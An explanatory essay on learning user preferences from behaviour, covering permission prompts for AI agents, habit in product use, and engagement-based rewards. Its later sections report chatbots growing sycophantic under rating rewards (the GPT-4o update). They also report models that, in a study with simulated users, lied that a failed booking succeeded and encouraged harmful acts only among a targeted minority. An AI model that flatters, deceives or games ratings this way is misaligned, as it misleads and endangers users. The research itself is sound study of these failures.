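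One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and asked about the rest, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group began by choosing a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who had to decide about everything approved 40% of the unrequested actions. When the model screened requests, people approved 46%. People who had set their own rules had the most say over the system, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They approved each of the seven actions at a higher rate than either of the other groups.

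The 67% isn't quite a fair comparison, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't get those prompts. But the gap remains when we count all the unrequested actions in that group, including those the rules allowed or blocked automatically, since 60% of them went ahead. With b = 1, the choice formula gives a utility difference of −0.39 for the people who decided about everything and +0.42 for those who set rules. As with the cookie banners, changing the interface reverses the inferred preference.

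Participants put off most decisions until a prompt appeared, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Before the simulated day began, they had also answered questions about whether an assistant should do such things at all. They later received prompts for 56 unrequested actions that they had said it should never take, and approved 24 of them.

It's hard to say which answer a learner should treat as the person's preference. Someone who objects to an assistant reading her messages may change her mind when she sees the reason for it, in which case the approval is better evidence. Or she may have just been clicking through a list. Yan notes that the study can't show why people changed their decisions. No real money or messages were at stake, so people may have approved requests too easily. But the experiment compared the same actions with the same descriptions, so differences between the requests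 can't explain the result.

Permission prompts also limit what a person can say. Many agents offer a choice between allowing a tool once and always allowing it. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a salesperson whose agent asks to search files for a price list. Tired of prompts, the salesperson clicks "Always Allow". Later the agent searches the whole home directory without a prompt, because it is using the same tool.

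The prompt offered the salesperson nothing narrower than unlimited searching, but a learner that treats "Always Allow" as a choice would infer that the salesperson preferred unlimited searching to something narrower. Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that offers narrower permissions. It might let the person permit searches of one file or folder, and it prompts the person again if the agent goes outside that limit.

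In a test of ConLeash with 16 people, 13 said they normally used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Participants gave a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% under ordinary prompts. So people who repeatedly click "Allow Once" may be willing to give lasting permission and object only to how much it would cover, which a learner couldn't discover from ordinary prompts.

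The study is small, and Li and colleagues were testing their own system. A tired person can also click on a carefully limited option without reading it, though the limits reduce the damage from a careless click. Li and colleagues also examined 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which agents made 1,435 tool calls. By their definition, 291 of those calls, about one in five, went beyond what the developer had previously authorised, and a blanket "Always Allow" would have let them all through.

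### Predicting the next answer

Researchers were trying to learn from past answers which permissions people would grant well before there were AI agents. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) studied 131 people who used modified Android phones for about a month. Roughly once a day, the phone told them that an app had just accessed something sensitive, such as their location or text messages, and asked whether they would have allowed it. Participants wanted to deny 60% of these requests. The phones had granted every one, because in that version of Android, installing an app gave it all the permissions it asked for. The 60% figure may be somewhat high, since participants' answers had no effect and they gave up nothing by saying no.

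The researchers trained a model to predict participants' answers and reported an accuracy of 96.8%. That looks less impressive given that 53% of participants gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Whether these participants were using the app at the time made no significant difference to their answers. Wijesekera and colleagues call them "Defaulters", though many of them denied nearly everything. One version of the model predicted the Defaulters' answers with about 99% accuracy, but its accuracy for everyone else was only 75%.

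By definition, guessing a Defaulter's usual answer is right at least 90% of the time. Some Defaulters may have had firm views about privacy, in which case the guess would also match what they wanted. Others may have fallen into the habit of pressing one button. Their answers would look the same in the model's data, and the model would get the same excellent score on both groups.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents. About 200 people decided whether an imaginary personal assistant could share their data with various tools. They could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once or never share. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their other answers, background information and the choices of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4%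 for predictions made with high confidence, but these covered only about a quarter of the requests.

About 69% of the answers in the test were "always share", so a program that always predicted sharing would have scored 69%, compared with the model's 85.1%. With none of a person's past decisions to go on, the model scored 66.9%, slightly below that 69% baseline. It reached 77.7% after seeing the person's answers to between one and four queries, so it did learn something about individuals. But the researchers scored it only on "always" and "never" answers. This left out the more than half of all answers that were for one occasion only, presumably the cases where people were less sure.

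The answers weren't always good evidence of what people wanted. Some of the requests were for data the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed such data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A person who hands over her passport number because she thinks a domestic flight requires it probably doesn't want to share it needlessly. But a model that learned to share the number in such cases would get a higher accuracy score.

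*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a prototype coding agent that changes its behaviour in response to approvals. The agent uses a model to estimate whether an action needs the developer's attention, based on features such as the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often she has approved or denied similar actions. After five approvals of changes to a minor file, the agent is less likely to ask about that file again. It also treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that she prefers fewer check-ins, and may then skip the review of low-risk plans.

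The average Claude Code user, with a 97% approval rate, would pass this threshold easily. In the simple model from earlier, a developer who considers no requests approves 100% of them. One who considers every request, 12% of which are unwanted, approves 88%. The rule would therefore relax supervision for the developer who considers nothing, while the careful one would keep getting prompts.

The first developer might still want fewer interruptions, as Hedwig infers. Of 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed by Shukla and colleagues, 11 preferred check-ins only at key milestones. But a person can be tired of prompts and still not want the agent to take the actions that the prompts cover. Hedwig partly guards against confusing the two by accounting for how carefully a developer reviews changes, enforcing fixed limits that approvals can't override, and letting her withdraw trust from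 part of a project.

Nobody has yet tested Hedwig's inferences on real developers. Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, wrote down what each would want, and generated 20 approvals and denials for each from those descriptions. Hedwig called for more check-ins with the cautious developer. But every approval in this test reflected the preferences the researchers had written, so the result doesn't show what Hedwig would learn from someone who was tired.

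High accuracy on real people also wouldn't show that a system has learned their preferences if the test only measures how well it predicts their next click. A program that always predicted "approve" would have matched Anthropic's testers on 86% of the dangerous commands, and it would have let all those commands through. To show that a system has learned more than habit, researchers would have to test it on requests where habit and preference are likely to differ. They could ask people beforehand, with the consequences explained and no work waiting, which actions they would refuse. They could then plant some of those actions in an ordinary working day and check whether the system's prediction matches the considered answer or the click.

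## When does habitual use show what people want?

A developer who approves a coding agent's every command without reading it may still open the same agent each morning. Opening it looks like better evidence of what she wants than her approvals, since nobody prompts her to come back and she could use something else. Suppose she has done this every working day for two years. She may have a lasting preference for the agent, meaning that she would pick it whatever she had used before. Or her past use may itself make her more likely to use it again, which economists call state dependence.

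State dependence can be reasonable, since a user who has learned an assistant's shortcuts may work faster with it than with a rival. But she may also keep using it only out of habit.

### Two products, one record

Suppose 100 programmers use coding assistants, and every week for a year the same 50 use A and the other 50 use B. One explanation is that each programmer prefers the assistant they use. Another is that none of them has a preference, and each started with the assistant their first employer supplied and kept using it out of habit. Both explanations predict the same record, so a second year of the same choices would not distinguish them.

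In the choice formula, habit adds a term h to whichever product the person used last. Say a programmer who used A last week picks it again 95% of the time. With b = 1, the learner can infer only that

u(A) − u(B) + h = ln(95/5) = 2.9

To separate taste from habit, the learner has to observe what the user chooses after a week with B, when habit favours B. If she then picks A 90% of the time, u(A) − u(B) − h = 2.2, so her taste for A is about 2.6 and her habit only 0.4. If she picks A 10% of the time, the two values swap, and most of her loyalty to A is habit. If someone has never used B, the learner has no second equation and can't separate the two.

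A forced interruption can help separate preference from habit. Suppose 50 people use A because they prefer it and another 50 use it out of habit. If A breaks down for a month and everybody has to use B, the first group will go back when A returns, while the second will stay with B. A temporary price change works in much the same way, because people with a lasting preference go back to their earlier choice once the old price returns. If the price of A rises permanently, the learner can compare existing users with newcomers, who choose at the new price without an existing habit. When existing users with similar needs keep A much more often than newcomers choose it, the gap is a sign of state dependence.

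### Renewing a health plan

In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) used newcomers' choices to study employees at a large American firm. The firm had replaced most of its health plans and required everyone to actively choose from the new set. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, although premiums changed substantially.

*Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (Handel, 2014) reports that the most comprehensive plan became $2,000 more expensive relative to the other plans in the second year. Employees who joined that year were much less likely to choose it than those who had joined a year earlier and could keep it by doing nothing. Each group had about 1,500 people, and the two were almost identical demographically. A preference learner that treated the earlier group's renewals as deliberate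 choices would have inferred that many of those employees thought the extra coverage was worth the extra $2,000.

Handel estimates that employees lost an average of $2,032 a year by not moving to the plan that suited them best. The figure depends on a model of their health risks and attitude to risk, and it assumes inertia didn't affect the active choices. It doesn't distinguish people who failed to reconsider from those who found switching too much trouble, but either way their renewals were poor evidence of what they wanted at the new prices.

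A learner that correctly infers what each employee wants could still leave employees worse off as a group by correcting everyone's choice. In Handel's simulation, cutting inertia by three-quarters led healthier employees to leave the comprehensive plan, which raised its premiums until few people chose it. Overall welfare fell by more than $100 per family per year.

### Paying people to try another search engine

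The health-plan study compares people who knew roughly what they were buying, but users of a dominant product may never have tried anything else. Google, for example, handles about 90% of the world's web searches. Its users may like it best, may not have thought about the choice, or may misjudge its rivals.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited American computer users from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The 1,461 people in the final sample kept the extension for two months, and 96% of them used Google at the start. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups.

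| Group of Google users | What happened to them | Bing's later share of their searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Saw unrelated instructions about bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Said which engine they wanted, then got help setting it | 2.5% |
| Changed default | Could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, then heard nothing more | 40% |
| Paid trial | Could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, then made an active choice | 22% |

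Only 1.2% of the active-choice group chose Bing, so effort and inattention weren't keeping many people from an engine they already thought was better. That result alone isn't solid proof that Google's users prefer Google, because 58% of those offered $10 for a two-week trial switched to Bing, and a third of those who switched kept it when they later made an active choice with no more money on offer.

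People who accept such offers probably care less than others about their search engine, so the fairest comparison is between whole groups, including everyone who declined. With b = 1, Bing's 2.5% share in the active-choice group gives a utility difference of 3.7 in favour of Google, and its 22% share in the paid-trial group gives 1.3. Random assignment made the groups similar initially, so experience of Bing explains most of the difference between these two estimates. An active choice removes the default but doesn't give people experience of a product they haven't tried.

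How the trial changed users' minds is less clear. Of those who stayed with Bing afterward, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it, with some giving both reasons. Users who were pleasantly surprised had stayed loyal to Google partly because they were wrong about Bing. Those who got used to Bing may just have exchanged one habit for another, and might switch back after two weeks of Google. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge both readings and find that their predictions about the market hardly depend on which is right. The difference matters more to a preference learner, because only the surprised users have revealed a taste they had before the trial.

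The changed-default group shows how quickly people can build up a new record of steady use. Among those who took the $10 and switched, Bing's share was 66% after a week and still 46% after two months. When the researchers asked people in this group why they were still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. The search histories of people who preferred Bing would look like those of people who just hadn't changed back. Using a model, the researchers estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine.

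Bing's existing users behaved differently. When asked to choose, 14% moved to Google, and paying them to try Google did not significantly change the result. They seem to have known Google already, so a Bing user's active choice to stay was better evidence of preference than a Google user's. This part of the experiment had only 65 people, though.

Steady use was also a poor guide to how strongly people felt. A $1 payment was enough to bring Bing's share to 31% during the trial, yet $25 raised it only to 74%. Use barely changed when quality fell. For some people trying Bing, the extension reversed the order of the results on every page without telling them. They rated Bing clearly lower than others trying it did, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance. The true fall might have been as large as 9 points.

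People who take paid surveys may be unusually willing to change search engine for a few dollars, and the experiment didn't cover phones. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, a fourth has consulted for Google on litigation, and Microsoft supplied data on Bing searches for another part of the study.

### Do people override defaults that don't suit them?

An American court ruled in 2024 that Google was a monopolist that had behaved anticompetitively, partly by paying to be the default search engine. Google is appealing. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), a Google vice president, writes that people use Google because they want to. Google's appeal brief offers some evidence for this. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* reports that Google's search share is 80% on Windows computers,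 even though they come with Microsoft's Edge browser, which defaults to Bing.

*Models V. Markets* makes a broader version of the case, arguing that people regularly use several search services and override defaults that don't match their preferences, and that default-like strategies didn't win Google the markets for specialised search. On this view, a default's strength depends on factors such as how complex the task is, how much there is to learn, and whether people can take their data with them or reverse the choice. The International Center for Law & Economics, which lists the paper as affiliated scholarship, has questioned in a regulatory filing whether Google's market position meets the British criteria for regulation.

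Google's opponents also have interests at stake. DuckDuckGo (2026), a rival search engine, told the appeals court that Google's defaults distort what consumers choose. The Justice Department, which brought the case, collected trial testimony including that of Mikhail Parakhin, then a Microsoft executive, who said people "very rarely switch defaults".

The Windows figure is evidence against the claim that everyone stays with the default, since leaving Edge takes some effort. But many of the people who leave may have brought a Google habit from a phone or an old computer, and anyone who downloads Google's Chrome browser for another reason gets Google search as the default. The figure shows that people will go to some trouble to keep using Google, which we would expect whether they prefer it or are just used to it.

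The search experiment supports part of each case. The researchers conclude that most people prefer Google, some of them strongly. In their model, removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share of American desktop searches from 11% to 24%, still well behind Google. They also estimate that making Bing the default everywhere would cost the average user $73 a year, because many people would be stuck with an engine they liked less. A learner that predicted "Google" for everyone would usually be right but would be wrong about a sizeable minority, and search histories wouldn't identify them.

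### Using something more than one means to

A person can know a product well, be free to leave, and still use it more than she wants. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report their 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on the participants' phones measured the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To detect habit, the researchers ran an experiment. For three weeks they paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction had lasted, so some of the earlier use had happened only because people had used the apps before.

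Habit alone doesn't show that people were doing something they didn't want to do. The researchers therefore let another random group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Someone with no self-control problem would have little reason to pay for limits on her own phone use.

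The researchers fitted a model to both results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%, so a learner can't subtract 31% from everyone's screen time. The participants had answered Facebook advertisements, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably increased the effect. Short-video feeds have also spread widely since 2020.

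One philosophical objection to calling those 48 minutes unwanted is that the person wanted the limit on Monday and the videos on Tuesday, and the estimate gives priority to Monday's choice. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the two choices would conflict and the question would stay open. Monday's choice is better evidence of what people want here, because they kept using the limits for months after experiencing them. Even so, the excess use doesn't mean they would be better off without social media. The researchers estimate the loss from the excess use at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is small compared with most estimates of the platforms' value to their users.

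Users can't fully correct the record of their use themselves. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that people pay little attention to how today's use increases tomorrow's, and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

### Staying because everyone else does

Even a careful user with excellent self-control may use a product she wishes did not exist. Suppose a student would rate her life at 0 if a social media platform had never existed. Her classmates are all on it, so staying off would leave her out and lower her rating to −10. Joining would raise it to −4, so she joins. An analyst using revealed preference would correctly infer that using the platform is 6 points better for her than not using it, but would be wrong to infer that the platform has improved her life.

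In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the user's own. The average user would pay $24 to have this happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users got negative value from the platform they were using.

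The students' choices could have real consequences, but the second question was harder to make realistic. In an earlier version of the paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) explain that the mass deactivation would go ahead only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely placed a lower value on the platform's existence, so doubt that it would happen probably didn't produce the result.

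When asked whether they would rather live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The exact shares are uncertain, and students may feel more pressure to join than older people do. But only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, so they weren't simply hostile to technology. The most common reason people gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist was fear of missing out.

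The tests in the two-product example would not reveal such a trap, because they show only what a person picks while everyone can use the product. When an interruption ended, the student's classmates would return to the platform and she would follow, which would look like a lasting taste for it. Detecting the trap requires asking about an alternative in which her friends stay off the platform too.

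### Discovering a taste

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, drop the assumption made so far that the user knows how much she enjoys what she uses. In their theoretical model, a consumer has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. Each time she consumes something, she compares how much she enjoyed it with what she expected, and updates her beliefs using least squares, a standard statistical method. What she can learn depends on which things she has consumed together.

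The average surprise from consuming a bundle is

expected surprise = sum over its parts of amount × (true value − believed value)

Suppose the developer always uses her assistant inside one code editor. She believes the assistant is worth 5 to her and the editor 1, but in fact the assistant is worth 1 and the editor 5. Together they give her the 6 she expected. The surprise is (1 − 5) + (5 − 1) = 0, so on average her daily work gives her no reason to change her mind, however long she goes on. If she used the assistant in another editor whose value she knew, the assistant would fall 4 points short of her expectations, and she would begin to see her mistake.

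In the model, consuming one thing at a time is the best way to discover tastes, and a seller who knows the consumer's mistakes can choose bundles that keep her from correcting them. A seller who doesn't know them can still slow her learning, most effectively by offering more of the popular combinations she has already had. New combinations that split up the old ones speed up her learning. This implies that a preference learner could find out more from a month of varied consumption than from a year of the same combinations.

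The paper is not based on an experiment, and real people don't remember every experience or weigh it like a statistician. It also assumes that tastes are fixed, which rules out the possibility that people who tried Bing grew to like it. But the problem it identifies doesn't depend on those details. A user who has never experienced two things separately can be sincerely wrong about which one she likes. Her habit and her own account of it will then agree, and both will mislead a preference learner.

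### When a habit is good evidence

The developer's two years of using her assistant are good evidence that she wants it if she has tried the alternatives, could easily stop using it and doesn't regret how she uses it. If one of these conditions fails, the learner can usually still infer something narrower.

Experience means having used a rival for real work long enough to get past the awkward first days. Two weeks was enough to change many people's minds about a search engine, but a coding assistant may well take longer. The experience should also be fairly recent, because a comparison made before a price rise or a major update is out of date, as the health-plan renewals were. Without such experience, her continued use shows that the assistant is good enough to keep her from looking for another, but not that she would choose it over a rival she had tried.

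How easily someone can leave an assistant depends on more than the subscription. If a worker's whole team shares prompts and settings built for one assistant, leaving would cut her off from her colleagues' work. Her continued use would then show that she prefers using the assistant to being the odd one out. That is enough reason to renew her licence this month, but a poor reason to tell her employer that she likes the product.

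Regret is the hardest to check because people are only partly aware of it, so a lack of complaints doesn't rule it out. The learner can look at what a user chooses in advance, such as a time limit, a reminder to stop or a plan to do some tasks by hand. If she keeps setting limits and running past them, she probably wants the assistant but less of it, and the learner should give more weight to her choice of the assistant than to the hours she spends using it.

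The most convincing record would come from a developer who has both assistants installed, pays monthly for each and opens A for nine tasks in ten. She can compare them every day, so a few weeks of her choices would be better evidence than two years of use by someone who has only opened A.

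## What do AI systems learn from ratings, clicks and return visits?

Companies know how long each user stayed, what she clicked and when she came back, but few know which users have tried a rival product or regret the hours they spent. A record of this behaviour becomes an engagement signal when a company treats it as a sign of value. Misreading these signals does more harm when a system is trained on them. An assistant that misreads the developer's privacy setting makes one mistake, but a system that misreads her clicks and learns to get more of them may give her more and more of something she doesn't want.

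### Longer sessions can be worth less

This can happen even at a company that only wants its users to be happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self scrolls through a feed of, say, videos. Each video appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gains v from the average video while it is still interested, and after each video it stays interested with probability q. Each video also takes time that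 would have been worth W to her elsewhere. They call p the "moreishness" of the content, and they count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's utility.

On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos while she is interested, and gains v − W from each. After that she watches another p/(1 − p) because she is hooked, and loses W on each. Adding these up gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

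average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects the session to leave her worse off. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so her interest lasts five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the company makes its videos more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in videos | Her average utility |
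|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, her sessions almost triple in length while her utility falls by 90%, and then she quits. A company that tracked only session length would think it was succeeding until it lost one of its keenest users, and it wouldn't know why. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no utility.

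Session length also doesn't show why sessions have grown. Suppose the average session has gone from five videos to ten. If the videos now hold her real interest for longer (q = 0.9, p = 0), her utility has doubled to 20. If they have only become more moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.83), it has halved to 5. Padding can also lengthen sessions and lower her utility, even if the videos are no more moreish. If a tutorial series now takes ten videos to cover what used to take five, and each is worth 1.5 to her instead of 3, her utility also falls to 5.

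Engagement can still be a good guide in this model if no content is very moreish and every item is worth about the same. The longest sessions then come close to giving users the most utility. A company's content is probably moreish if sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, or if many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes foresight that users may not have. In the model, the reflective self knows how much it will get out of a visit, but in the experiment with phone time limits, people were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Someone who underestimates p may keep opening the app after it has stopped being worthwhile, and then the company won't get the warning that her quitting would have given.

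### What Twitter users said they wanted

On a real platform, nobody can observe p or v, but researchers can ask users about what the ranking shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023 for their paper *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all twenty tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them. Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

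Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. A preference learner that used time spent would have inferred that users clearly preferred the ranking, and its data would have given no basis for treating political tweets differently.

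Anger probably explains part of the gap. The political tweets that the ranking selected expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones, and they made readers angrier too. It can be hard not to reply to an infuriating tweet, and the ranking scores a tweet higher when a person is likely to reply, whether or not they will be glad they did.

Despite these results, engagement still has some value as evidence. The ranking did slightly better overall than recent tweets from accounts that users had chosen to follow, which are a strong baseline. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and people may have got tired of answering questions about some twenty tweets.

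When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, the feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Tweets attacking those opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Such a feed might match what people say they want and still leave them with a poorer understanding of the other side. However, there were only twenty tweets to choose from, so there may have been few civil ones from opponents to include.

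### How a rating becomes a reward

Chatbot companies have similar records. The developer reads a reply and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or just types her next message. A company can save each reply with the conversation before it and a label, which is 1 if she pressed thumbs-up and 0 if she didn't. It then trains a reward model to predict the label for new replies, and trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores higher. The company can reward continued conversation in the same way, by setting the label to 1 if the user writes again within, say, ten minutes.

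A reward of this kind is harder to interpret than one from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched two clips side by side, so their mood was the same for both. A thumbs-up rates a single reply and may depend on the user's mood, the topic or how the chat has gone so far. Not rating is also the default, so a reply gets the same 0 from a user who disliked it but did nothing as from one who loved it but never rates anything.

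A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings learns to produce whatever makes people press the button, which isn't quite the same as satisfying them. Suppose a plain, accurate reply satisfies 90% of readers, and 2% of those satisfied readers press thumbs-up. A flattering reply satisfies only 60%, but 5% of those readers press it. The thumbs-up rates are 1.8% and 3%, so training will favour the flattering reply.

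### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem like this with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It finished rolling out an update on 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

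OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the reward from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are

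- candid reply: 1.0 + 0.5 × w
- flattering reply: 0.4 + 0.9 × w

The candid reply scores higher when w is below 1.5. Above 1.5, training favours the flattering reply, even though users' judgements of the two replies and the primary reward for each have not changed.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If flattery earns good ratings in training, it will probably earn them in the test too, so the result was weaker evidence for the update than it appeared. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly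 off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update also changed how the company used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. But it took the problem seriously enough to promise that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches even when A/B tests look good.

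### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

Meta has published a much longer account of training a chatbot for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users create the characters and chat with them mostly for fun and company. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested each of eight new versions on randomly chosen users for a week, and seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly the average user engaged during the week) and 19.4% in depth (how much people engaged if they engaged at all).

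In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, breadth would be better evidence of value than depth, because people decide on reflection whether to open an app, whereas their sessions can get longer because they are hooked. But people also return out of habit, and a week is too short to find out whether they regret it. The tests measured engagement because that was Meta's goal, so they can't show whether users were glad of the extra time. Some other changes look like improvements for users. For example, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second version and the eighth.

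The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared replies and picked the more engaging one. Meta also trained models to predict whether real users would, for example, continue the chat within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found that four biases made these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards.

Users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The model trained on these ratings therefore scored long-winded answers above clarifying questions, even though a good final answer may depend on asking one first.

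Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when they were saying thank you and good night. The model learned to associate the reaction with flattery and friendly farewells, which Nie and colleagues see as the same problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT.

The balance of positive and negative reactions varied a lot between activities such as romantic role-play and generating images. If users give a thumbs-up to 8% of replies in one activity and 2% in another, a model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the activity, without learning anything about the quality of a reply. A chatbot trained on those predictions might learn to steer people towards the activity with the higher rate.

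Finally, the models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat. A poor reply in a cheerful conversation could score higher than a good reply in a tense one.

The users in all these cases were behaving normally. Someone who presses thumbs-up as she says good night may be sincerely thanking the character for the whole conversation, and the mistake is to credit it all to the last message. Meta kept its predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or press thumbs-up, but used them only to help choose training examples.

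Meta's twelfth version showed that training too hard on annotators' preferences can also cause problems. Before releasing a version, the company checked how often its reward models scored the new replies above the old ones. For the twelfth version, this win rate reached 70.7% on conversations from users, well above the usual range, but fell to 43.7% on internal conversations. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues conclude that the training had pushed it towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

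A reward model for chat also goes out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in later batches of live chats at about chance level. So even a company that wants engagement and measures it directly can't count on getting more of it by optimizing heavily for predicted engagement.

### Learning which users to flatter

Averages can hide what happens to a minority. A few users may reward replies that most people would object to, and a chatbot may be able to identify those users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Developers were at the time becoming more interested in training on user ratings, which are free, fit a company's commercial goals and allow personalised replies.

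Their experiments used simulated users, played by language models, who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers repeatedly retrained small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on these ratings. In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, so they would rate a failed booking as a success.

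In another scenario, people tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, used the chatbot as a therapist. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and kept giving everybody else sensible advice. It could recognise the 2% from background information about their character.

To see why such a small group can matter, suppose that 98% of users give a thumbs-up to sensible advice 80% of the time and to harmful encouragement 20% of the time, while the other 2% do the reverse.

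| What the chatbot does | Average thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 21.2% |
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 80.0% |

Targeting the 2% adds just 1.2 percentage points, but the reward doesn't penalize it, so training can still produce it. A developer who watched the average rating would see a small improvement. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the targeting either, since the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before its training.

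Williams and colleagues also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the error, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

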